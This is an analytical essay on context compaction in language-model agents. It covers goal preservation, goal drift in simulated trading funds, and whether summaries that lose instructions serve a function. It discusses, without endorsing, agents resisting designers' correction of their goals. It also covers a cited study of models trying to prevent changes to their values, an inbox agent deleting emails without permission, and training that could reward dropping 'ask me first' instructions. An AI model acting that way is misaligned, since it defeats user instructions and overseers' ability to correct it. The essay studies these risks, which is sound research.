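Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories and redesign their own personalities, and suggests that for them, keeping the same goals might be a key part of survival. Such an agent could give up its whole history without regret if it no longer needed the history to achieve its goals.

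Bostrom also describes situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might change its goals to please others who care what they are. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store, given how unlikely that part is to make a difference.

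The exception for storage space is the most relevant to compaction, and it resembles Anderson and Schooler's rule for when to stop considering a memory. But most goals are short. A 20-token goal takes up 1 per cent of a 2,000-token summary, so dropping it would rarely save much space. A long list of rules that hardly ever apply would be a better candidate to drop.

### When does an agent protect its goal?

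*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the argument depends on how an agent evaluates its future. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that always gives a perfect score. Suppose it would win 60 of its next 100 games if it kept its goal, but only 10 if it replaced it, because it would stop trying. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value these options.

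| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming the change won't affect how it plays | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking into account how the change will affect its play | 60 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent has no preference, so it might make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. It values an action as

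expected [ *u*(what happens next) + γ × value of what its later self will do ]

Here *u* is the agent's present goal, which it also uses to value everything its later self does, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later results. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy, it will change only into versions that serve its original goal equally well. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has an earlier version of this result, which assumes that an agent changes itself only if it expects a definite improvement.

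Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well as judged by their original goals. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do. The result also implies that the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in the original goal.

A model that summarizes its history without considering how it will act on the summary is like the ignorant agent. Even a model that knows the summary will replace its history may not work out what it would do without its goal.

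### How much follows from the argument?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate this requirement, because it no longer has the goal once the change is complete.

But the gardener still wants the garden to flourish next summer when she takes the pill, so taking it seems a poor choice given that goal. A reply in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* makes the related point that AI systems may well judge the whole future by their present values, roughly as people do. If so, they will protect their goals even if rationality doesn't require every agent to do so.

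In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Such an agent wouldn't always preserve its desires. Suppose it wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, and pressing either button makes it want to press the other. When it presses the left button, it does what it wanted and changes its goal.

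Gallow still finds a bias towards preserving desires. In one of his examples, an agent can keep its desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. So it compares the better of two outcomes with a single outcome. If how much it likes each of the three outcomes is drawn independently from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two-thirds of the time.

That tendency is weak, and Gallow finds no general bias towards most of the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources. He also warns against assuming that an agent will pursue everything that would help it. Being a billionaire, for example, would help many people achieve their aims, but few think trying to become one is worth the effort.

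His results include a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, which would favour compaction over stopping at the context limit. But real agents' desires aren't random, because developers train them to do particular kinds of work.

According to *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a decision about compaction, we can avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that the agent can assign a number to each outcome.

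### How much risk should the agent accept?

Suppose an agent has reached its context limit and can either stop or continue from a summary. Let V0 be the value of stopping, Vc the value of continuing with its goal intact, and Vd the value of continuing with an altered goal, all judged by its present goal. If *p* is the chance that compaction alters the goal, the agent should continue when

(1 − *p*) × Vc + *p* × Vd > V0

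If Vc is greater than both V0 and Vd, this is the same as

*p* < (Vc − V0) / (Vc − Vd)

For the inbox agent, handing over a partial list of suggestions might be worth 40, finishing the list 90, and deleting emails without permission −10. The limit is then (90 − 40) / (90 + 10) = 0.5, so the agent should accept compaction unless its goal is more likely than not to change.

Small risks add up, however. If each compaction has an independent 2 per cent chance of altering the goal, and nothing later restores it, the chance of an altered goal after *n* compactions is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 49.7 per cent for 34 compactions and 50.7 per cent for 35. If the agent must finish the task to get the 90, it should therefore accept a task that requires 34 compactions and refuse one that requires 35.

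An agent that considered only the next compaction would miss this. It would accept every time, because accepting has an expected value of 88 if that compaction is the last, while stopping is worth 40.

The answer also depends on how bad the altered goal would be. If the agent would still produce a useful list, worth perhaps 50, then continuing would be better than stopping even if its goal were certain to be altered. *Self-Aware Systems* makes a similar point about systems facing defeat in war, which would rather accept changes that preserve some of their goals than be destroyed.

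In practice, an agent may do better to store its goal word for word, which would take perhaps 20 tokens, than to stop or trust the summary. If that cut the risk from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent per compaction, the agent could accept 692 compactions instead of 34 and would lose most of its reason to refuse.

### What would it want to keep?

A goal-directed agent should therefore protect its goals and let most other things go. The inbox agent should keep track of what it is trying to achieve and any facts that would be hard to recover, but it doesn't need the wording of 300 newsletters.

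This gives users only limited reassurance, because the agent would protect the goal it actually has. Suppose the inbox agent's final goal is a tidy inbox, and it treats the instruction to wait as an obstacle. A summary without the instruction would serve that goal better, so the agent would have a reason to leave the instruction out. If its goal is to do what the user wants, it has a reason to keep the instruction.

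An agent could also protect a goal too well. If the user changes her mind and asks for a list of emails to answer, an agent that copied its old goal into every summary might go back to looking for emails to delete. The user would need a way to replace the copied goal.

In most products, the harness starts compaction automatically, so the agent has no chance to refuse. It has more of a choice if it decides when to compact, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, or writes its own summary.

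### Where is an agent's goal?

Whether compaction threatens an agent's goal depends on where the goal is stored. Some of an agent's goals come from training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. A general tendency to be helpful is probably stored in the weights, which compaction doesn't change.

A goal can also be in the system prompt, which the harness sends again with every call. If a company uses the system prompt to tell an agent to minimize the fund's carbon emissions, that instruction will still be there after a hundred compactions.

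Compaction directly rewrites only the history, where users make most of their specific requests. The agent's goal of doing what the user asks may be in both its weights and its system prompt, but the request itself may be only in the history. If the summary changes the request, the agent can pursue that goal faithfully and still do the wrong thing.

Some designs try to keep the request. In *CompactionRL*, the summary is supposed to include the original goal, and the agent keeps its most recent steps exactly. *RECAP* (2026) explains why training on task success gives only rough guidance about what a summary should contain. The agent gets one score for the whole task, and the effect of each summary depends on everything that happens after it, including later compactions.

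A summary can also add aims that nobody gave the agent. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps. The compactor may then invent a plan, and the agent can't later distinguish it from something it learned while working. The paper's remedy is to check each summary against the history and remove unsupported entries, so that the next compaction starts from the corrected summary.

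### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Agents can also move away from a goal while its exact wording is still in their context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt set one goal, either maximizing profits or minimizing emissions, and no stock served both. The agent then received news reports and stakeholder emails that pushed it towards the other goal without directly ordering it to change.

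The main drift score compares an agent's investments under this pressure with its investments without it. If the share of the budget that goes to the right stocks falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. The researchers tested four models, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other goal completely, significantly reduced drift in every case.

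In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the first phase lasted only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some of which had a first phase of 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents generally drifted more through inaction, such as not selling the high-emission stocks they already held.

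Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with one token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt couldn't explain much of it. When they replaced the agent's past responses with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such responses. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

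Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though these are also now well behind the best. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models showed drift over 30 steps.

But many models drifted when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Over the next ten steps, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the system prompt. In a version where the goal had switched after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

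The researchers also had models pursue profits for 15 steps and then edited the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. They may have missed the edit or given more weight to their past behaviour. Either way, sending the right goal with every call doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it.

### Could compaction reduce drift?

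These findings suggest that compaction might sometimes help an agent keep to its goal. If agents drift by copying their past actions, removing the detailed record of those actions should reduce the drift. But a single sentence in the summary, such as "the fund has focused on profitable stocks", could be enough to continue it.

*ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) uses summaries partly to keep a web-browsing agent from losing track of its goal. Its summarizer keeps details only for the current subgoal and condenses finished work. It also compares planned actions with expert advice and corrects the agent when they disagree, so better results wouldn't show that the shorter history caused them.

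The trading experiments didn't replace the history with a summary, so they can't show whether compaction helps or harms. A fairly simple extension would give a new model either GPT-4o-mini's full drifted history or a summary of it, with the same system prompt in both cases. If the model recovered more often with the summary, compaction would have reduced the drift.

Zahn and Chana come closer to isolating the effect of compaction, because the same model that lost project decisions over three rounds of summarizing retained every decision when it had the full conversation. They describe this loss as goal drift, but decisions such as how often to retry a request are details of how to do the job. The model could have forgotten all of them and still been trying to build the same software.

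Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. But there seems to be little or no evidence that a current model deliberately protects a goal from being lost in its own summary. A summary that preserves the goal wouldn't show this, because the model might have kept the goal out of habit or because training had rewarded keeping it.

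A better test would vary whether summarization could erase the model's goal. Researchers could put the goal either in the system prompt or only in the history, and tell the model that its summary will either replace the history or go into an archive. A model that anticipates losing its goal should record it most precisely when the goal is only in the history and the summary will replace that history. If it records the goal equally precisely in all four cases, it probably just writes down the task whenever it summarizes.

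## Does the argument carry over from evolved memory to built summarizers?

A model that copies its goal into every summary out of habit behaves just like one that does so to protect the goal. But if training rewarded the habit because it kept agents on task, then keeping agents on task is, in one sense, the habit's purpose. Philosophers have distinguished this sense of purpose from at least two others. How far Schacter's defence of memory errors extends to compaction depends partly on which sense we mean.

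### Three senses of "function"

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only pumping is their function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied this idea to natural selection. On their accounts, a trait's function is whatever it did in past organisms that led selection to favour it. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective.

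Robert Cummins (1975) defined function without reference to history. To find a part's function, we pick something the whole system can do and ask what the part contributes to it. The heart contributes to circulation by pumping. But its thump helps a doctor detect a faulty valve, so the thump also has a function if we want to explain how the doctor does that.

In a third sense, a thing is for whatever its designer intended. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone made it to do that, even if it has never opened one.

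The claim that compaction is functional means something different in each sense. In Wright's sense, compaction's function is to let agents work past the context limit, because that is why developers keep it in their products. This history explains why agents summarize at all, but not why a summary left out a particular sentence.

Compaction has a function in Cummins's sense because it contributes to an agent's ability to finish long tasks. But this standard is easy to meet. Unless we specify which abilities matter, even losing the instruction to wait has a function, because it helps the inbox agent empty an inbox quickly.

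In the designer's sense, whether an omission is a failure depends on what the developer asked for. Salle and colleagues told their compactors to include constraints that should persist, so a summary that left out the rules against cheating failed at its intended job. Anthropic's default request doesn't mention standing instructions, so the same omission is harder to call a failure in this sense.

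### A space between arches

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned in 1979 against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Their best-known example is St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where artists put mosaics in the tapering triangular spaces between the round arches under a dome. Setting a dome on arches like these always leaves such spaces, although the mosaics fit so beautifully that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them.

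Schacter treats memory errors as by-products, something like the triangular space, so his claim is compatible with this warning. Boyer (2010) goes further in *Extending the range of adaptive misbelief*, arguing that many supposed distortions suggest a highly functional memory, which balances the effort of acquiring information against the benefit of decisions that suit the situation. He also points out that psychologists who call a memory distorted are comparing it with a standard they often leave unstated. That is a fair complaint, but a memory system can strike a good balance overall even if some of its errors contribute nothing.

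Summaries save money and omit instructions, but it would be the same mistake to conclude that omitting instructions saves money. The inbox user's instruction took up only about ten tokens, so leaving it out saved very little.

### What is human memory for?

Fernández describes a "storage conception" of memory, in which memory is supposed to preserve the content of past experiences, and a memory is distorted if it doesn't match the experience it came from. He thinks this view will appeal to people who value memory as evidence about the past. Other benefits of memory, such as making sense of one's own behaviour, depend more on whether a memory fits with the person's other thoughts and feelings.

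Fernández also argues that a memory can be good for someone even if her memory malfunctioned in producing it. A broken alarm clock can let a tired person get the sleep she needs, but it is still broken. So evidence that an error helped someone doesn't show that her memory was working properly.

Felipe De Brigard (2014) argues that remembering is only one job of a larger system, which recombines pieces of experience into events that might have happened or might happen later. People misremember so often, and in such regular ways, that he doesn't think we should treat all these errors as malfunctions. Kourken Michaelian (2016) goes further and argues that to remember is to imagine an episode from one's own past, using a generally reliable system. The person doesn't need to have kept information from the original experience.

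Robins objects that this view makes some errors hard to explain, such as the DRM error, which depends on having retained the list. She favours a mixed theory, in which people store information about particular events but piece it together when they recall it. Michaelian could reply that the system usually draws on the original event, and that he denies only that it must. Even so, the error is a poor argument for doing without stored detail. A compactor that adds a typical step to an otherwise accurate summary also relied on the full history it had just read.

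Mahr and Csibra (2018) think that accounts based on imagining the future don't explain why people care whether they really remember something. They argue that episodic memory helps people justify what they say about the past. Someone who remembers seeing Tom pay can insist that he paid, while someone who only has the impression that he did should be more careful. In their view, this matters especially for entitlements and obligations, which people can often justify only by referring to a particular event. For example, if Ann promised to lend Ben her car on Friday, nothing about the car shows it, so Ben has to refer to the promise.

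If Mahr and Csibra are right, episodic memory exists partly to keep an accurate record of commitments. A person who remembers the gist of a conversation but forgets her promise has then lost something her memory should have kept. Schacter's defence would apply much better to the imagined office furniture than to the forgotten promise.

However, a memory that helps people justify claims might work better if it were convincing rather than true. Ben would gain by sincerely remembering that Ann had promised him the car for the whole weekend, even if she hadn't. But Ann was there too and could dispute this, and people stop trusting someone whose claims keep turning out to be wrong. The pressure towards accuracy therefore depends on other people being able to check the claims.

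The dispute remains open, but settling it wouldn't determine what users should expect from agents. Even if human memory existed only to help people imagine the future, a user who told an agent to wait would still want it to wait.

### What is different about an agent?

Arguments about the effort of searching through memories carry over to agents better than arguments about the effort of keeping them, because an agent is limited by how much it can read, not by how much it can store.

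An agent can also look up much of what a summary drops, while a person who has completely forgotten a detail may have nowhere to look. This makes many losses less harmful, but it also weakens the case for deleting anything, since the agent could set the text aside instead. (Agents don't always benefit from this option. Saving the full context to a file didn't raise scores in Salle and colleagues' experiments.)

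How much information an agent can lose and still perform well also depends on the task. Salle and colleagues cite a study in which a GPT-5 agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on a set of web-research questions but 0.1 on a task whose answers depended on almost every line of the input.

A compactor is also much easier to change than a brain. Evolution can only modify existing brains, so it may be unable to separate a useful process from the errors that come with it. A developer can add a sentence to the compactor's prompt, or keep the user's instructions in a separate list that the compactor never rewrites.

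Finally, evolved memory has a long history of selection. If an error has survived it, this is some reason to suspect that removing the error would do harm, even if nobody knows how. (Gould and Lewontin would call this a weak reason.) A compactor that is just a general model with a prompt has no such history of its own, so its errors don't justify the same suspicion. The model learned to summarize during its general training, and probably nobody adjusted its summaries according to whether an agent later kept its promises.

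Millikan's account allows new things to have functions. A chameleon may turn a colour that no chameleon has turned before, and the colour still has the function of matching the background, because the mechanism that produced it has a history of matching chameleons to their backgrounds. A new summary could likewise get a function from its compactor, but only one that the compactor's history supports. Developers revise their prompts and keep the ones that work, which is a mild kind of selection. But they mostly see test scores and complaints, and an instruction missing from a summary may never affect either.

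### Compactors with a history of their own

Some compactors have a selection history, because developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training makes what it did in the higher-reward attempts more likely. If the attempts include writing summaries, training can also change how the model writes them.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer models this way, as Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. Composer works until its context reaches a fixed length and then receives a request to summarize. It has some scratch space to think about what to keep before it writes the summary. It then continues from the summary and a few other items, such as its plan and the remaining tasks. One attempt can include several summaries, and the final reward applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt.

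Cassano and Rush compared Composer's summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt, which was thousands of tokens long and had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. The tuned prompt produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's averaged about 1,000, from a prompt that said little more than "Please summarize the conversation". They report that Composer's summaries halved the error due to compaction, whether the model compacted at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. The benchmark is Cursor's own, so an independent test would be useful.

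They also print a summary from an attempt to get the game *Doom* running on a simulated processor. It condenses more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 and covers the user's goal, the fixes so far and what was still broken. It also records that Composer had rewritten parts of the simulator the user had supplied. The user hadn't forbidden this but might well want to know. This fact probably stayed in the summary because the rest of the work depended on it.

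*CompactionRL* used a similar method and separated the effect of training the summaries from that of training the agent to work with them. Every part of a run received the same reward, based on whether the final result was correct. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two coding tests, always with compaction on.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash: SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7-Flash: Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-4.5-Air: SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.5-Air: Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
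|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| With compaction, but without training the summaries | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, including the summaries | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came without training the summaries, while nearly all of the gain on Terminal-Bench depended on training them. The results are averages of three runs, and the smaller differences could be chance.

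*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler case, in which a model read a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model replaced its memory with a new one of at most 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answered a question from the memory alone. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The smaller of the two models tested answered 81 per cent of questions correctly on 7,000-token documents and 72 per cent at 3.5 million tokens. The original model, reading everything at once, fell from 52 per cent at 7,000 tokens to under 2 per cent at 896,000. But MemAgent had the question while it was reading, which a compactor usually doesn't.

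Two other systems, ReSum and Context-Folding, apply training differently. Salle and colleagues say that ReSum fine-tunes its summarizer separately and uses reinforcement learning to adapt the agent to the summaries. According to *CompactionRL*, this reinforcement learning didn't improve the summarizer. In Context-Folding, an agent branches off to do part of a task and then folds those steps into a summary.

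### The function follows the reward

If training shaped a compactor, its function in Wright's sense is whatever earned the reward. For MemAgent, that function is to keep what helps answer the question. The reward has no term for brevity or forgetting. The model has to drop some of what it reads because its memory has a fixed size, so even here the information loss looks like a by-product.

Composer's reward is broader and depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Additional rewards cover coding style and communication. The model also loses reward for some bad habits, such as leaving items on its to-do list unfinished, which encourages it to keep track of at least some of its own commitments.

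The agent is also penalised for effort, which should favour summaries that save it from repeating work. The penalty grows more slowly as a run gets longer, so this effect is weakest in long runs, where the agent compacts most.

Cursor also tests whether the model follows users' rules and avoids editing code when they only ask a question. It lists these tests as evaluations, not among the rewards it describes. If Cursor uses the results to choose which version to release, that is also selection, but much less precise.

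A reward for correct results can still protect some instructions. In *CompactionRL*, Claude Opus 5 compared the trained summaries with those of a model that had trained without compaction. The largest improvement among five qualities was in how well the summaries preserved the task's requirements and constraints, which rose from 3.67 to 4.00 on a five-point scale. This makes sense for coding tasks, where an agent that forgets a requirement will often fail the tests, but the reward doesn't protect rules that the tests don't check.

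After a summary, the *CompactionRL* agent restarts with an instruction to continue "without asking any further questions". That is sensible on a benchmark where nobody can answer, but for the inbox agent it would contradict the user's instruction.

Training could also make a compactor worse at keeping rules. If training rewards only finished work, and agents finish more when they don't stop to ask permission, then attempts whose summaries omit "ask me first" will tend to earn more reward. After enough training, dropping the instruction could become part of the compactor's function in Wright's sense, but the user would have no more reason to welcome the loss than if it were an accident.

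Most omissions are probably side effects of training rather than habits it favored because they helped. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and two succeed. Yu and colleagues subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so the successes get 0.75 and the failures −0.25. Training then applies that number to every memory the model wrote during the attempt, including lines that had nothing to do with the answer. Over many questions the misplaced credit and blame should mostly average out, but a harmless or slightly bad habit could survive because it happened to accompany success. Gould and Lewontin's warning against assuming that every trait is an adaptation therefore applies to trained compactors too.

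*RECAP* adds a different reward, which depends on whether the agent behaves after compaction as it would have with its full history. For each token the agent writes, the method compares the probabilities that the model gives with the summary, *q*, and with the full history, *p*. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

sum of *q* × ln(*q* / *p*) over the possible next tokens

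This reward could protect a prohibition even when no task score measures whether the agent obeys it. The penalty increases if the agent would have waited with its full history but deletes emails after reading the summary. Adding this reward to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, raised its score from 58.2 to 62.8 per cent on web research and from 46.8 to 51.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

However, the measure treats harmful and harmless differences in behaviour alike. Suppose a single token decides whether the model deletes an email without authorization, and the chance of deletion is 1 per cent with the full history and 50 per cent with the summary. The penalty is about 1.6. If the summary changes the chance of writing "OK" rather than "Sure" from 90 to 50 per cent, the penalty is about 0.5. Four harmless changes like this would add up to about 2, more than the penalty for the unauthorized deletion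 risk.

The full-history agent may also be a bad example to copy. In the experiments on side constraints, Qwen3 and Gemma mostly ignored an instruction at the start of a long history, so a summary that preserved their behaviour perfectly would have preserved this failure too.

### A test for a single loss

A loss can have a function and still be bad for the user, so we need to test the effect on the user directly. Suppose the agent kept the item, and keeping it took no space from anything else and added no expense or delay. The test is whether the agent would then do worse, judged by everything the user cares about. The agent would still read the item, so the item could still distract or mislead it.

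Losing an item was useful if the agent would have done worse had it kept the item. If the agent would have done better, the loss was a by-product or a defect, and if it would have done the same, the item didn't matter.

Researchers have compared whole histories with summaries, which is a much rougher test. In *CompactionRL*, the fully trained GLM-4.5-Air agent solved 66.4 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with compaction and 61.8 per cent with a longer window and no compaction. The gain may not come from losing text, because the agent had trained on summaries and compaction let it work through up to 320,000 tokens in total, compared with 160,000 in the longer window. In *RECAP*, by contrast, models that trained and worked with a 128,000-token window and no compaction scored slightly higher than the best compacting ones. Some items in a history can also help while others hurt, which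 a comparison of totals would hide.

Dropping old tool output is the loss most likely to be useful. If an agent reads a file, changes it and later sees the old version in its context, it might try to edit code that no longer exists. A strong model may ignore the old version, in which case keeping it makes no difference.

*CompactionRL* describes a case in which an old result did mislead an agent. A summary gave a database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later run had succeeded. The agent kept trying to fix a problem that no longer existed, and failed the task. It needed to know which result was current. Removing the old failure from the summary would have helped, but so would adding the later success.

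A superseded plan is a similar case. If the summary keeps only "rewrite the login page", the agent may start doing so, and it would have been better off with no record of the plan. If the summary keeps "we planned to rewrite the login page, but the user said to leave it alone", the agent is less likely to make the same plan again. So losing a bare plan can be useful, but losing the reason the agent abandoned it usually isn't.

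By this test, losing a standing prohibition is almost never useful. In the inbox experiment, agents made fewer unauthorized deletions when they got the instruction back. Keeping a prohibition could do harm if the user has since withdrawn it, but then the agent should also keep a record of the withdrawal.

This case also shows why the test has to include everything the user cares about. If we counted only how many unwanted emails the agent removed, an agent that kept the prohibition would score lower because it would stop and wait, and losing the prohibition would count as useful.

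### The best reply on each side

Someone who wants to extend Schacter's defence to compaction can argue that the defence never depended on evolution. Compaction can also be worth having despite its errors, and a trained compactor even has a history of selection. They can also object that it is unrealistic to test a compactor as if it could have kept one more item without using more space. Every item in a real context takes up space, and a compactor can't shorten the context if it keeps everything someone might later want.

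Showing that a lossy summarizer is worth having isn't enough when a better one is easily available. Nobody can redesign the brain to imagine the future just as well without ever confusing imagination with memory, but a developer can keep a ten-token instruction outside the summary without changing the rest of the process. Limited space explains the loss of detail from 300 newsletters, but not the loss of one short sentence.

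The by-product argument carries over fairly well to losses that nobody knows how to prevent. A compactor, much like a person, can't tell in advance which of a thousand small details will matter, and a separate list for each kind would soon grow as long as the history. The argument carries over badly to instructions and promises, because a developer can often recognize them as important before anyone knows the next question.
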